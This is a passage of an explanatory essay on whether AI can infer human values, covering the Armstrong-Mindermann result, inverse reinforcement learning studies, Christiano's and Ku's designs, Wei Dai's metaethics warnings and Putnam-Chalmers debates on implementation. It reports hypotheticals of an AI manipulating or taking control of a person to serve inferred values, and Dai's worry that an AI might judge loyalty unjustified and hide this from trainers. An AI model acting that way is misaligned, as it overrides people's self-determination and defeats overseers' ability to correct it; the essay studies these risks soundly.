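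The AI researcher Rohin Shah, who republished one of Armstrong's blog posts on the result, noted that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He thought the result suggested, but did not prove, that the complexity penalties engineers use in machine learning would also fail.

### What remains a conjecture

The useless pairs are nearly as simple as any pair can be, but Occam's razor would choose one of them only if the reasonable pair is more complex. The reasonable pair is the one that agrees with human judgments about what people want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is more complex and support this with informal arguments.

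They begin with how much information the reasonable pair must contain. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for various goods. The reasonable pair must include the fact that irrelevant numbers influence people, how much they influence Anna in particular, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It therefore contains a map of Anna's irrationality, which gives how bad her mistake would be in every situation she could face. Among the useless pairs, the map is blank for the indifferent and greedy pairs, on which she never makes a mistake, and uniform for the anti-greedy pair, on which she makes an equally bad one at every step.

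This argument shows that the reasonable pair is complex. But Anna's policy is complex too, and what matters is whether the pair contains much information that the policy doesn't.

The paper's better argument is that judgments about rationality depend on who makes them. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate a standard axiom of decision theory. Their subjects disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Even the order of questions in a survey can change how people assess their own values. If two careful judges would divide the same policy into wants and mistakes differently, then a particular division must contain some information about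 the judge that isn't in the policy.

Proponents of this view can also point to the long search by philosophers and economists for a simple rule that infers what people want from what they do. Economists' theory of revealed preference is the most explicit attempt, but it assumes that people are rational, so it treats someone who fails to reach a goal as never having wanted it.

### Kokotajlo's reply

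Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher with a background in philosophy, thought that these arguments left a large gap. Anna's brain might produce her behavior by having certain wants and pursuing them in a certain flawed way. In that case, the shortest program for her policy may be the reasonable pair itself. Each useless pair would then have to contain the reasonable pair to reproduce her policy, so it would be slightly longer. This is consistent with everything the paper proves about the useless pairs.

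The reply is stronger than it may look, because under a strict version of Occam's razor, small differences in length greatly change an explanation's probability. In the usual formulation, every additional bit halves that probability, so a pair nearly as simple as the reasonable one, only 20 bits longer, would be about a million times less probable.

Kokotajlo also argued that the paper's reasoning would make Occam's razor useless in physics, a conclusion few people draw. Physicists explain the history of the universe by combining laws with initial conditions. Someone could instead propose that the universe began as an empty void and that its only law is "and then all of this happens", followed by the complete history. Or the initial conditions could contain the whole history, with laws that do nothing. By the paper's reasoning, these theories are nearly as short as the best theory in physics.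 Replying that physicists care only about prediction doesn't answer the objection, because they also want to know what would have happened if somebody had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet, and they can't work that out from a law that merely lists the actual events.

Armstrong answered that physicists' work corresponds to finding Anna's policy, which already includes what she would do in situations that never arise. Dividing the policy into wants and mistakes is a further task. Physicists with unlimited data and perfect reasoning could finish their work, but observers of Anna with the same advantages would still have to decide what she wants. This seems right, because a bad theory of physics can give wrong answers about experiments that someone could perform, while all the compatible pairs agree about everything Anna would do.

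Armstrong's main answer was that the reasonable pair should be longer than a program that generates only Anna's policy, because the pair also generates a map of her mistakes. Similarly, a compressed file that unpacks into two pictures has to be larger than one that unpacks into only the first, if the second picture is detailed and mostly unrelated to the first.

Kokotajlo objected that this assumes what Armstrong needed to prove. If the shortest way to generate the policy is through the reasonable pair, then the map adds no complexity. Armstrong conceded that this was possible. But it would require a simple way to get from the policy to the map, and he took the fact that nobody had found one as evidence against the possibility.

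Kokotajlo's argument is logically stronger on this point. The conjecture is unproven, and people's failure to find a simple rule is weak evidence that none exists, since no one has searched systematically through short programs for human behavior. Kokotajlo pointed out that physicists' lack of a complete theory doesn't make anyone doubt that a simple one exists.

Still, his hypothesis requires the reasonable pair to be the very shortest. A commenter argued that this would be surprising, because a great many pairs must have about the same complexity. The commenter would also be "astonished" if a reward function in people's heads drove their behavior. The reversed pair is a particular problem because which version is shorter may depend on the programming language. In a language designed for minimizing costs, the shortest description of Anna might list pain, hunger and humiliation as positive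 numbers that she tries to keep small. An AI that took these numbers for her values would try to increase them.

Kokotajlo didn't believe the hypothesis himself. He suspected better theories of the brain would describe it with many components, which wouldn't divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. People would then have to debate which components an AI should serve and which it should improve on, and he thought the answer might depend on philosophical questions that evidence can't settle. He and Armstrong therefore disagree about whether the paper establishes its conclusion, but both think Occam's razor is probably not enough to infer values.

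### An agent whose whole program is known

Armstrong illustrates the problem with a simple, fully transparent agent, H. H can press button 0 or button 1, and an outside observer controls a third button, X. H's entire algorithm is to start by pressing button 0 once a turn, switch to its other button whenever the observer presses X, and shut off after a large number of turns.

Suppose H runs for ten turns and the observer presses X once, after the sixth turn. H presses button 0 six times and button 1 four times. Armstrong gives three reward functions that fit this agent.

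| What H wants | What X does to H | H's score out of 10 | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses of button 0 | Coerces it, like brain surgery against its will | 6 | Keep the observer away from X |
| Presses of button 1 | Frees it from an irksome obligation | 4 | Press X once before the first turn |
| Presses of whichever button it currently favors | Changes its tastes | 10 | Nothing |

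The list could be longer. A commenter asked why H shouldn't want to press as many buttons as possible, of either kind. H would also score 10 by that measure.

Another commenter thought the example left out the relevant facts. If pressing X made a living creature less fit to survive, a biologist would say that X had damaged it, which would favor the reading that X is coercion. This may well be a sensible test, but it assumes that whatever harms an organism's fitness also corrupts its values. Plenty of people use contraception, which reduces their fitness, without thinking their values have been corrupted. H's program is also far simpler than a brain, and a richer program might contain more clues about what its owner wants.

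The override button matters because drugs, propaganda and brain surgery can similarly change what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI that can leave a person alone or turn him into an efficient pursuer of some new goal. Suppose the AI is almost certain that this would violate his real values, but gives a small probability to a reward function under which he really does want the new goal once altered. If the new goal is easy enough to satisfy and doesn't interfere much with his original values, altering him maximizes expected reward. The danger resembles Yudkowsky's example of the programmer who ends up craving iron, but here it arises even though the AI is almost certain that the person wouldn't really value the new goal.

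The danger would remain even if the AI knew the person's values perfectly. Since he pursues them imperfectly, the AI could satisfy them better by taking control of him and making him pursue them efficiently. The paper notes that its formalism cannot represent self-determination, which most people would want to protect in such a case.

### Which assumptions would be enough

People can work out what others want. If a friend arrives late and upset, nearly everyone concludes that she wanted to be on time and misjudged the traffic. The theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. In the exchange with Kokotajlo, Armstrong added that separating wants from mistakes is simple for anyone who already has a human understanding of other minds, but that this understanding is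 very hard to write in code. The reasonable pair would be short in a programming language with human psychology built in, but the normative assumptions would then be part of the language.

A commenter on Armstrong's post argued that a few obvious assumptions are enough to infer values. He gave the example of picking up a knife that morning and making a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself. If we assume that people are better than random at getting what they want, this one choice lets us reject both the anti-greedy and the indifferent accounts of him. He proposed scoring each pair on how well it predicts people's choices, with a bonus if the reward function by itself favors what they do and a penalty for complexity.

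Armstrong agreed that any particular bad pair was easy to reject. But many others would remain, and he thought that by the time someone had added enough information to exclude them all, they would have written the correct reward function by hand. Even the assumption that people do better than random at getting what they want is risky. Another participant asked what would happen if human activity was making a terrible future more likely than random behavior would. The AI might then conclude that people want that future.

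Neither of them wanted to abandon inverse reinforcement learning, and researchers have since studied what it can infer under particular assumptions. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that every such method needs a model of how people's wants lead to their behavior. They expect all realistic models to be somewhat wrong, so they ask how wrong a model can be before it leads to bad conclusions about what people want.

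*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows that what an observer can infer about a person's values depends heavily on the assumed model of how she chooses. The paper considers someone who is still discovering what she likes. If the observer assumes only that her choices become nearly optimal on average, he can learn her favorite option but not how much she values the others. For example, if a diner always orders beef, he can't tell whether she likes lentils almost as much or detests them.

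If the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality instead, her lapses help him recover the whole reward function apart from a constant. If she orders beef 73 percent of the time and lentils 27 percent, the difference in value between them is ln(0.73/0.27)/β, where β measures how reliably she picks the better option. Beef is worth about 1 more than lentils if β is 1, and about 4 more if β is 0.25. The observer can't determine β from her orders alone, because a careless diner with strong preferences makes the same orders as a careful diner with weak ones.

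Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) make a weaker assumption in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. They require only an upper limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible behavior, not a model of people's mistakes. Each person's behavior then rules out every reward function under which they would fall further short than their limit allows. Combining enough people can narrow the possibilities a great deal, even if none of them behaves optimally. But somebody has to set the limits in advance. And a reward function that values everything equally, a slight variant of the indifferent pair's empty reward function, can never be ruled out this way because all behavior is optimal under it. The researchers need further criteria to exclude it.

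Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study an observer who sees someone's choices but not how those choices turn out. If a diner has a good meal half the time at a certain restaurant but remembers half of the bad meals as good, she will think that 75 percent of her meals there were good. If she misremembers every restaurant in this way, her choices will follow exactly the same pattern as those of a diner with an accurate memory in a town with better restaurants. In simulations, classifiers trained to tell users with distorted memories from users with accurate ones did no better than chance.

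If the bias is confirmation bias, which grows with the user's confidence, the observer can do better by making a favorite option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a biased one explains the failures away and persists. In the simulations, 16 forced failures were enough to distinguish the two types with high reliability. Biechy and colleagues consider even this far too disruptive to try on real users.

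The experiment works because the observer has only two kinds of user to choose between. Outside the simulation, someone who goes back to a failing restaurant may be biased, but she may also be loyal to the owner or enjoy the walk there. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows how Anna would respond to every possible series of failures, so he would learn nothing new from running the experiment on her. An intervention can reveal more of someone's policy, but deciding which parts are mistakes requires an assumption.

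Researchers now apply the same methods to AI systems. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had language models play games in which their earnings could conflict with another player's, with equality or with the environment. They estimated each model's values together with five features of how it made decisions, such as how far it looked ahead and how often it repeated its last move. A change in one set of estimates can offset a change in the other, because a model's low contribution to a common fund may come from indifference to the other player or from a failure to plan.

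Abels and colleagues made the problem manageable by fixing the general form of both the values and the flaws in advance. Models fitted to one game helped to predict choices in the others. By itself this is weak evidence that the estimated values are correct, since the wrong values, paired with suitable flaws, can predict behavior just as well. But the researchers had also told the language models what to care about, and the estimates broadly matched those instructions. Where they didn't, it is hard to know whether the estimate was wrong or the language model hadn't adopted the values it was given. This check isn't possible for people, because there are no instructions to compare the estimates with.

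## The case against building one metaethical theory into an AI

If Armstrong and Mindermann are right that nobody can infer a person's values without a normative assumption, somebody has to choose that assumption and may choose badly. Ku's program contains a fairly specific one, that what Anna ought to value depends on her own higher-order standards. In the discussion of Ku's 2021 talk, a commenter unconvinced by this theory asked why an AI should depend on it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had already proposed a design that seemed "more agnostic about meta-ethics".

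### Letting the simulated person decide

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to specify a goal precisely without first working out what is good. The goal refers to a detailed simulation of a person, such as Anna, in an imaginary environment with enormous computing power and as much time as she needs. The AI's values are whatever she eventually settles on. The AI doesn't have to run this simulation. It can reason about what Anna would probably conclude, just as we can tell that the product of two huge even numbers is even without multiplying them.

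Christiano thought this was the first precise goal to meet a "not terrible" bar, meaning an AI could pursue it without restrictions and the consequences wouldn't obviously be terrible. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

The design appeals to people who are unsure about metaethics because its builders don't need to settle the subject beforehand. If there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's standards, the simulated Anna might discover them after a thousand years of study and tell the AI to follow them. If moral claims only express attitudes, she might discover that and ask the AI to serve her attitudes. Ku's program would give either discovery much weight only if Anna's present standards treated it as a reason to change her values.

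Christiano's design still assumes that the conclusions a person reaches after long reflection are worth following. It would fail if there were moral facts that Anna never discovered, or discovered and didn't care about. A critic on LessWrong also argued that the procedure can't be a definition of human values, because we can already describe ways the reflection could get them wrong, such as through social pressure inside the simulation. That seems correct, but Christiano was proposing a tolerable goal for an AI, which is less ambitious than defining value.

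### Ku's reply

Ku answered that simulating a whole person means simulating that person's biases too. After centuries in a strange environment, Anna might be wiser, but she might also have kept all her moral blind spots, gone subtly insane, or developed values that no longer reflect the original Anna's. Christiano later raised a milder version of this worry, saying that the hypothetical people in his 2012 design would be very unlike real ones and might therefore reach bad conclusions. Ku compared the possible safeguards to epicycles, the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to planetary orbits to rescue a mistaken theory. Ku preferred to work out what good normative reasoning is and extrapolate from that.

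This is a reasonable criticism, but Ku's program simulates whole people too. The designs differ mainly in how they treat the results. Christiano's accepts whatever the simulated person decides, while Ku's gives little weight to an Anna who has gone insane, since her standards didn't lead her there. Ku can only filter out the insanity by relying on the theory the commenter doubted. If Anna reached an important insight in a way her present standards don't recognize, Ku's program would discount it as a distortion. Christiano's would keep it, along with any delusions she had picked up.

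Ku sympathized with the concern that a metaethical theory written into code might be brittle, and suggested that the AI could check the theory. The AI would work out what people mean by "ought" and compare this with the theory in its program. For example, if the program assumed that "ought" refers to what a person's own standards support, but the AI found that most people used the word to mean what a god commands, the builders would know that something was wrong. Ku hoped that an AI might eventually revise an adequate starting theory into the correct one. The builders could also make the AI show its reasoning and test how well it solved unrelated philosophical problems.

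The first of these checks is not very independent, because the AI would use Ku's theory of meaning to find out what people mean by "ought". A mistake in that theory could make a false metaethics look correct. The test on unrelated problems is more independent, but the builders would need to recognize a correct solution to a philosophical problem, and philosophers seldom agree on one.

### A lesson from cryptography

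Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, thinks this lack of agreement should make builders much more cautious. In his November 2025 essay *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, he recalls an internship in the cryptography department of a large software company. Someone elsewhere in the company had invented a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output is supposed to look random to anyone without the secret key. The inventor wanted to use it in a product and had rejected the standard advice to choose an established algorithm. Dai had no experience in breaking such programs, but he quickly found a way to predict the generator's future output from its past output, and the inventor gave up.

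Cryptographers have many experiences like this, and they warn one another not to "roll your own crypto". Dai would like people who work on AI to feel the same way about metaethics, but he thinks philosophers have a harder time learning the lesson. A critic can usually show only that a theory has an implication most people find unacceptable, and its author can accept the implication. If Ku's theory implied that a sufficiently rigid slave owner ought to keep his slaves, one reader might reject the theory and another might conclude that the slave owner really ought to keep them. Philosophy also has no equivalent of the established algorithms that a cautious programmer can use instead.

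Dai objects to deploying a metaethical theory in a system with enormous consequences before other people have reviewed it extensively and reached a consensus. He doesn't object to people inventing such theories. By that standard, Ku could publish the code and invite criticism, as Ku has done, but nobody should give its output to a superintelligence.

Dai's examples show how much could depend on the choice of theory. If moral realism is true, builders should design an AI to discover and follow objective moral truths, and aligning it with human values would be pointless. If realism is false, that design could be disastrous. Builders who assume non-cognitivism, which Dai takes to imply that people can't be wrong about their values, would see no reason for an AI to help people think about what they value. That would be disastrous if people can be wrong and need the help. Dai suspects that many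 alignment researchers assume non-cognitivism without noticing, because their designs never address how people should reflect on their values.

He suggests looking for designs that don't depend on controversial philosophy, and explaining, for each plausible metaethical position, why the outcome would be acceptable if that position were true. Researchers could also try to solve *metaphilosophy*, the question of what philosophical reasoning is and how to do it well. If neither approach looks feasible, they should say so to company leaders, officials and the public, and support pausing AI development.

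### How much should disagreement count?

Several readers of *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* questioned its comparison of metaethics to cryptography. Programmers can avoid inventing their own cryptography because well-tested alternatives exist, but one reader pointed out that no metaethical theory has survived comparable testing. Dai replied that the two are similar because people are overconfident in both. In philosophy, people confidently hold incompatible positions, accept conclusions that seem absurd even to themselves, and have explored only a tiny part of the space of possible arguments.

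Another reader denied that disagreement is a good reason for doubt. Suppose everyone accepts that if all facts are natural facts, then nothing is right or wrong independently of human attitudes. Some people find it more obvious that all facts are natural facts, so they accept the conclusion, while others find the conclusion so implausible that they reject the premise. The reader suggested asking where each group's intuition comes from. Societies reward strong beliefs about right and wrong, so people would probably feel that morality was independent of their attitudes whether or not it was. The reader therefore distrusted that feeling, but admitted that this explanation was not fully satisfying.

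This is a sensible way to investigate a disagreement, and it can justify more confidence than counting opinions. But moral realists can tell similar stories about their opponents, for example that a scientific education rewards people for believing only in natural facts. Deciding which story is better requires philosophical judgment of the kind Dai thinks people overrate in themselves.

Readers also asked why inventing one's own metaphilosophy was acceptable if inventing one's own metaethics was dangerous. Dai answered that philosophers have spent less effort on metaphilosophy, so they are more likely to have missed a solution that everyone would accept, though he didn't consider such a breakthrough very likely. Someone else predicted that people who took his advice would go along with those around them. This is a real risk, since the people around an AI researcher may also be making metaethical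 assumptions without noticing.

Some people think builders can leave metaethics to the AI. One contributor to LessWrong imagined an AI that reliably does what its user intends, and a well-meaning user who tells it to "maximize ethical goodness". The user may know little about metaethics but presumably intends "goodness" to include considerations that nobody has thought of yet, so the AI could work out the details. The contributor's main remaining worries were that the user might be selfish, or that persuasive AIs might have warped everyone's values before anyone gave the command.

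The argument makes it less plausible that an obedient AI would do something its user would immediately recognize as terrible. It helps less when the user has no settled intention. Someone who has never considered whether goodness is objective may not know what they want the AI to do if it isn't, and the AI would have to decide how to interpret the command. The AI would also have to be good at philosophy. In an interview with Forethought, a research organization, Dai discussed whether AIs' philosophical and strategic competence will inevitably lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, math and science.

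In the discussion of *Reminder*, a post about how much of morality remains unsolved, one participant concluded that people should ideally work on metaethics before building advanced AI. Since they probably won't, the participant thought they should keep AI narrow and humans in control. Moral decisions would then remain spread among many people, who can disagree and correct one another.

### Alignment against philosophical competence

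Dai had hoped for AIs that were both aligned with people and highly competent at philosophy, but in another post he argues that the two may conflict. Since metaethics is unsolved, an AI that understands the subject should be uncertain about it, and so can't be certain that serving people is right. It should give some probability to moral realism, and if there are objective moral truths, it should probably follow them when they conflict with what people want. It should also consider that its real values may be whatever it would endorse on reflection, which may differ from what any human would endorse.

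Dai thinks a wise human in this position would gather generally useful resources, avoid possible moral catastrophes, and wait until someone had solved moral philosophy. A wise AI would apparently do the same for itself. Training it to stay loyal to people might damage its reasoning. It might adopt a strong form of anti-realism because that view makes loyalty easiest to justify, or claim to be uncertain but never apply that uncertainty to its own values. It might also conclude that it shouldn't be so loyal and hide this from its trainers.

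A commenter replied that one system need not do everything. Some AIs might do philosophical research without seeing themselves as agents who should act on it. Others could use that research to plan on behalf of human institutions, and the rest could be tools that follow instructions. The commenter wasn't sure that this would remove the conflict. Another view is that the first aligned AIs will probably be assistants that let people correct them and have no philosophical views they want to act on.

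The argument depends on Dai's explicit assumption that an AI's philosophical beliefs can influence its motives. People's beliefs often influence theirs, but not always. A defense lawyer may doubt that her client deserves to win and still represent him faithfully. If builders can give an AI a similar commitment to its role, it could be uncertain about metaethics without becoming disloyal. If they can't, leaving the theory out of the AI's goal also has a drawback, because an AI open to every metaethical position is open to those on which it shouldn't serve people.

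### Whether preferences can represent values

Christiano's and Ku's designs both produce a utility function for an AI to maximize. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that a utility function is the wrong form for human values. They criticize what they call the *preferentist* approach, whose adherents typically accept at least two of these claims: that people approximately maximize a utility function, that rational agents maximize expected utility, that an AI should satisfy its user's preferences, and that an AI serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

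One objection is that some values are incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale. Suppose Anna can take a job abroad or stay near her sick father, and she prefers neither. A utility function would have to give both options the same number, say 7. If the employer then offered an extra day of vacation worth 0.01, the job would score 7.01, and according to the function she should take it. But many people in her position would be just as torn.

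Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several alternatives, including utilities that are ranges instead of single numbers. The job might be worth between 5 and 9 to Anna, and staying between 4 and 10. The extra day moves the job's range to between 5.01 and 9.01, which still overlaps the range for staying, so neither option is better. Ku's program has to output single numbers, so it would have to model Anna as either having a hidden preference or making a mistake. Ku's general approach could be adapted to use ranges, but the AI would then need a rule for acting when they overlap.

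Their other main objection is that preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from reasons and evaluative concepts such as loyalty and cruelty, which both describe and judge an action. Expected utility theory describes how to pursue preferences consistently but doesn't specify which ones are acceptable.

A defender of Ku can answer much of this. Ku's theory uses people's higher-order values to distinguish the preferences they have reason to keep from those they should give up. But it applies a cruel man's own standards to him, so his cruelty counts as wrong only if it violates them. Ku also represents these standards as utility functions. Anna, for example, may treat consistency as a requirement that every acceptable set of values must meet, but if the program scores it as one good among several, enough of another good could outweigh it.

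Two of the paper's objections to combining many people's preferences have less force against Ku. The first is that the calculation is intractable, but Ku assumes unlimited computing power. The second is that people have an incentive to misreport their preferences to influence the result, but Ku's program reads their brains instead of relying on what they report.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each AI with standards appropriate to its social role, which everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on. People who disagree about whether moral facts exist may still agree that an AI tutor should help students learn rather than write their essays for them. This approach avoids much of the metaethics but still raises ethical questions, because someone has to decide who has a stake and what makes an agreement fair. It also works best in the future that the researchers favor, in which many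 AIs have limited roles, because there is no established role for a single AI powerful enough to remake society.

The leading AI companies don't derive values from models of brains either. They write documents that describe how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, and train the models to behave that way. The writers can use words like "good" and "fair" without deciding what makes moral claims true. Staying neutral may be harder during training, when developers have to choose how a model should respond to a user whose moral views seem mistaken. If they always reward it for agreeing, they act as though people can't be wrong about their values, which is the hidden assumption that worries Dai.

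## Does a brain implement one algorithm or many?

Yudkowsky's and Ku's theories both require a fact about which algorithm Anna's brain runs, and Chappell doubted that physics provides one. Two other philosophers had already made a stronger claim, that practically any object runs any algorithm. If they were right, Anna's brain would run an algorithm on which she wants to starve.

### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

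In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued against the functionalism he had helped develop. An appendix offers a proof that every ordinary open system, meaning any object its surroundings can affect, implements every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule that determines which state comes next.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through Putnam's proof. Suppose a rock is to implement an automaton that alternates between states A and B. Light and gravity from the rock's surroundings keep changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Putnam divides seven minutes of the rock's history into seven stages and labels them alternately A and B.

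| Minute beginning at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of the rock | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| Label | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

"A" now stands for "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇", and "B" for "s₂, s₄ or s₆". With these labels, the rock alternates between A and B as required. The method works for any automaton, so the first three stages could equally be labeled "reads the menu", "believes the soup contains beef" and "orders the soup". But whoever assigns the labels must already know both the rock's history and the automaton's steps, and all the deliberation about soup comes from the labeling.

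John Searle argued for a similar conclusion in 1990, in less detail. He thought any physical system could be interpreted as implementing any computation, so his wall could be interpreted as running the word processor WordStar. He concluded that computation is something observers read into the physical world rather than a feature of it.

### What the rock would have done otherwise

Chalmers objects that Putnam's labels reproduce only one run of the automaton, while the automaton's rule also covers things that didn't happen. If a truck had driven past at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that was neither A nor B. And if the automaton has further states C and D that this run never reaches, nothing in the rock corresponds to them. Some critics object instead that "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" is not a natural state, but Chalmers sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states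 that could support this objection.

Chalmers then shows how to get around his own objection. Suppose the object contains a clock, which goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The analyst labels the clock's states with the dial at 1 as one run of the automaton, those with the dial at 2 as a run from a different starting state, and so on until every state has a label. All the transitions are now reliable, including those that never occur. So any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that has no inputs. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, because a mind responds to what happens to it.

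Adding inputs and outputs rules out the rock but leaves a problem that is almost as troubling. Suppose a machine always outputs 0 and keeps a list of every input it has received. An analyst can label each possible list with the state that some complicated automaton would have reached after those inputs. If that automaton tests whether numbers are prime and then outputs 0 regardless, the simple machine implements it, although nothing in the machine tests for primes. In general, any system with a dial and a complete record of its inputs implements every automaton that would behave as it does. Chalmers remarks that two people who behaved alike would then have the same mental states, as long as each carried a video camera and a dial.

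This would defeat any attempt to learn more about a person's values from the brain than from behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows Anna's whole policy but not her values, and a brain scan would not help. If Anna carried the camera and the dial, she would implement every automaton that fits her policy, whatever her neurons were doing.

Chalmers's solution is to require structure within each state. In a *combinatorial-state automaton*, a state is a list of parts, such as [hungry, expects beef, has seen the menu]. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the rule must give the right result for every combination of parts, including combinations that never come up. The record-keeping trick fails because a separate record in each region doesn't reflect what is happening in the others. The trick would work if every region recorded the contents of all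 the others, but a system with three parts would then triple in size at every step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger. Chalmers thinks that even such a system shouldn't count as an implementation, and that the definition needs a further clause to exclude it. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but leaves the details open.

The requirement of separate regions may also be too strict, because computers with virtual memory can store the same variable in different places at different times. But Chalmers can't simply drop it, because without something like it the new automata would be as easy to implement as the old ones. Ku's equation compares whole brain states and doesn't by itself require credences and preferences to occupy separate parts of the brain, so it also needs the compression criterion. That criterion would reject the camera trick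 because the invented algorithm doesn't help predict the brain's next physical state.

Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* replies to Chalmers with a more modest version of Putnam's result, limited to what a system actually does during a limited period. This may be a serious challenge for theories of consciousness, since it is odd to suppose that how Anna feels now depends on what her neurons would have done in other circumstances. It matters less for values, because part of what it means for Anna to prefer beef to lentils is that she would choose beef if offered both. An account of her preferences therefore has to include events that don't occur.

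### Many real algorithms in one brain

Chalmers's conditions show that a rock doesn't run every program, but not that a brain runs only one. He says that most physical systems implement more than one automaton and that a brain probably implements a great many, which differ in the part of the brain they describe and in how much detail. He regards each of these descriptions as objectively correct and thinks the choice between them may depend on our purposes.

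Some of these descriptions concern different parts of a system, as with the four-state device that was both a toggle and a memory. But two algorithms can also share all their parts. Suppose a component has two input wires and one output wire, each of which can carry a low, medium or high voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If "high" means yes and anything less means no, the output is yes only when both inputs are yes. If "medium or high" means yes, the output is yes when either input is. Both readings are correct for every possible input. Let the inputs represent whether a dish is tasty and whether it is ethically acceptable. The output is then yes only for dishes that are both on the first reading, and for dishes that are at least one of the two on the second.

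An analyst could try to choose between the readings by looking at what the output wire causes. If a muscle moves only when the voltage is high, the stricter reading explains the movement better. But if a medium voltage makes Anna ask the waiter a question, each reading explains some of her behavior.

Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation all allow a single system to implement several complex automata at once. So if implementing the right automaton is enough for having a mind, one system might have several minds, which Shagrir counts against the idea that computation is enough. Chalmers is more comfortable with one system having several minds. He suggests that mental properties belong to a physical system together with one of its automata, and that a computer running two sophisticated AI programs would have two minds. On his view, someone who asks what Anna's brain values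 has to specify which of its automata they mean.

### Rules for choosing among them

Ku's compression criterion is one way to choose. Ku doesn't give a formula for it, but the usual one, from the theory of minimum description length, selects the algorithm *D* and map *f* that minimize

*L*(*D*) + *L*(*f*) + *L*(*T* | *D*, *f*),

where *L* is length in bits and the last term is the length of whatever else is needed to reproduce the brain's transition function *T*. The formula assumes a particular programming language and a complete model of the brain.

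It also has an awkward tendency to favor descriptions without beliefs or desires. Suppose a neuron-by-neuron description of a small brain takes 900 bits. A description in terms of beliefs and desires takes only 100 bits, but its map takes 200, and the neural details it omits take another 700. The total is 1,000 bits, so the neuron-by-neuron description is shorter. If the analyst ignores the omitted details, the shortest description is the one-state automaton in which nothing ever happens. The program therefore has to rely heavily on Ku's other criteria, ambition and charity, to reach descriptions of a person.

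Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, starts from a simpler physical world. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each of which changes according to a fixed rule that depends on its neighbors, and an agent in such a world is just a pattern of cells. Oesterheld uses Bayes' theorem to extract the agent's utility function from the pattern. For a pattern *a* and a utility function *u*, the theorem states that

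*P*(*u* | *a*) = *P*(*a* | *u*) × *P*(*u*) / *P*(*a*).

*P*(*u*) is how plausible the utility function is before anyone looks at the agent, and *P*(*a* | *u*) is the probability that an agent with that utility function would look like this one. The result is a probability for every utility function, so the analyst doesn't need to settle on a single description. If the two candidates are equally plausible in advance, and a brain like Anna's is four times as likely in someone who likes beef as in someone who hates it, the probability that she likes beef is 80 percent.

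But the figure of four depends on how people with given wants tend to behave, which is the information about planning and mistakes that Armstrong and Mindermann thought no observation could provide. An analyst who believed that people generally act against their own wishes would reverse the likelihoods and get 20 percent. The rule also assumes that someone has already decided which cells make up the agent. Oesterheld describes the formalization as a first step that is not immediately applicable.

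A related rule, from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, asks whether a system is worth describing in terms of goals at all. It is a formal version of Dennett's contrast between the intentional stance and mechanical explanation. A *device* is a system that the analyst describes by listing what it does in response to each input, while an *agent* is one that the analyst describes by what it optimizes. Given a record of behavior *h*, Bayes' theorem gives

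*P*(agent | *h*) = *P*(*h* | agent) *P*(agent) / [*P*(*h* | agent) *P*(agent) + *P*(*h* | device) *P*(device)].

Orseau and colleagues illustrate this with an object moving through a grid. Suppose the object moves in four steps along the bottom edge of a 25-square grid, from one corner to the next. If devices are equally likely to go in any of four directions from each square, the chance of this path is (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256. If agents are equally likely to have any square as their goal, and take the shortest route there with vertical moves first, the chance is 1 in 25. If the object was initially as likely to be an agent as a device, observing this path raises the probability that it is an agent to 91 percent.

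If a tenth of devices follow the instruction "always go right", however, the probability falls to 28 percent. The answer therefore depends on which devices the analyst thought of. The rule also uses only behavior, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that any goals fit any behavior still applies.

### Networks with nothing hidden

Nobody has a complete causal model of a human brain, but researchers have complete models of artificial neural networks, because they can read every connection. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out from these connections which algorithm a network has learned. If a complete causal model were enough to find a single algorithm, it should be enough for these networks.

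Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two inner layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are many ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

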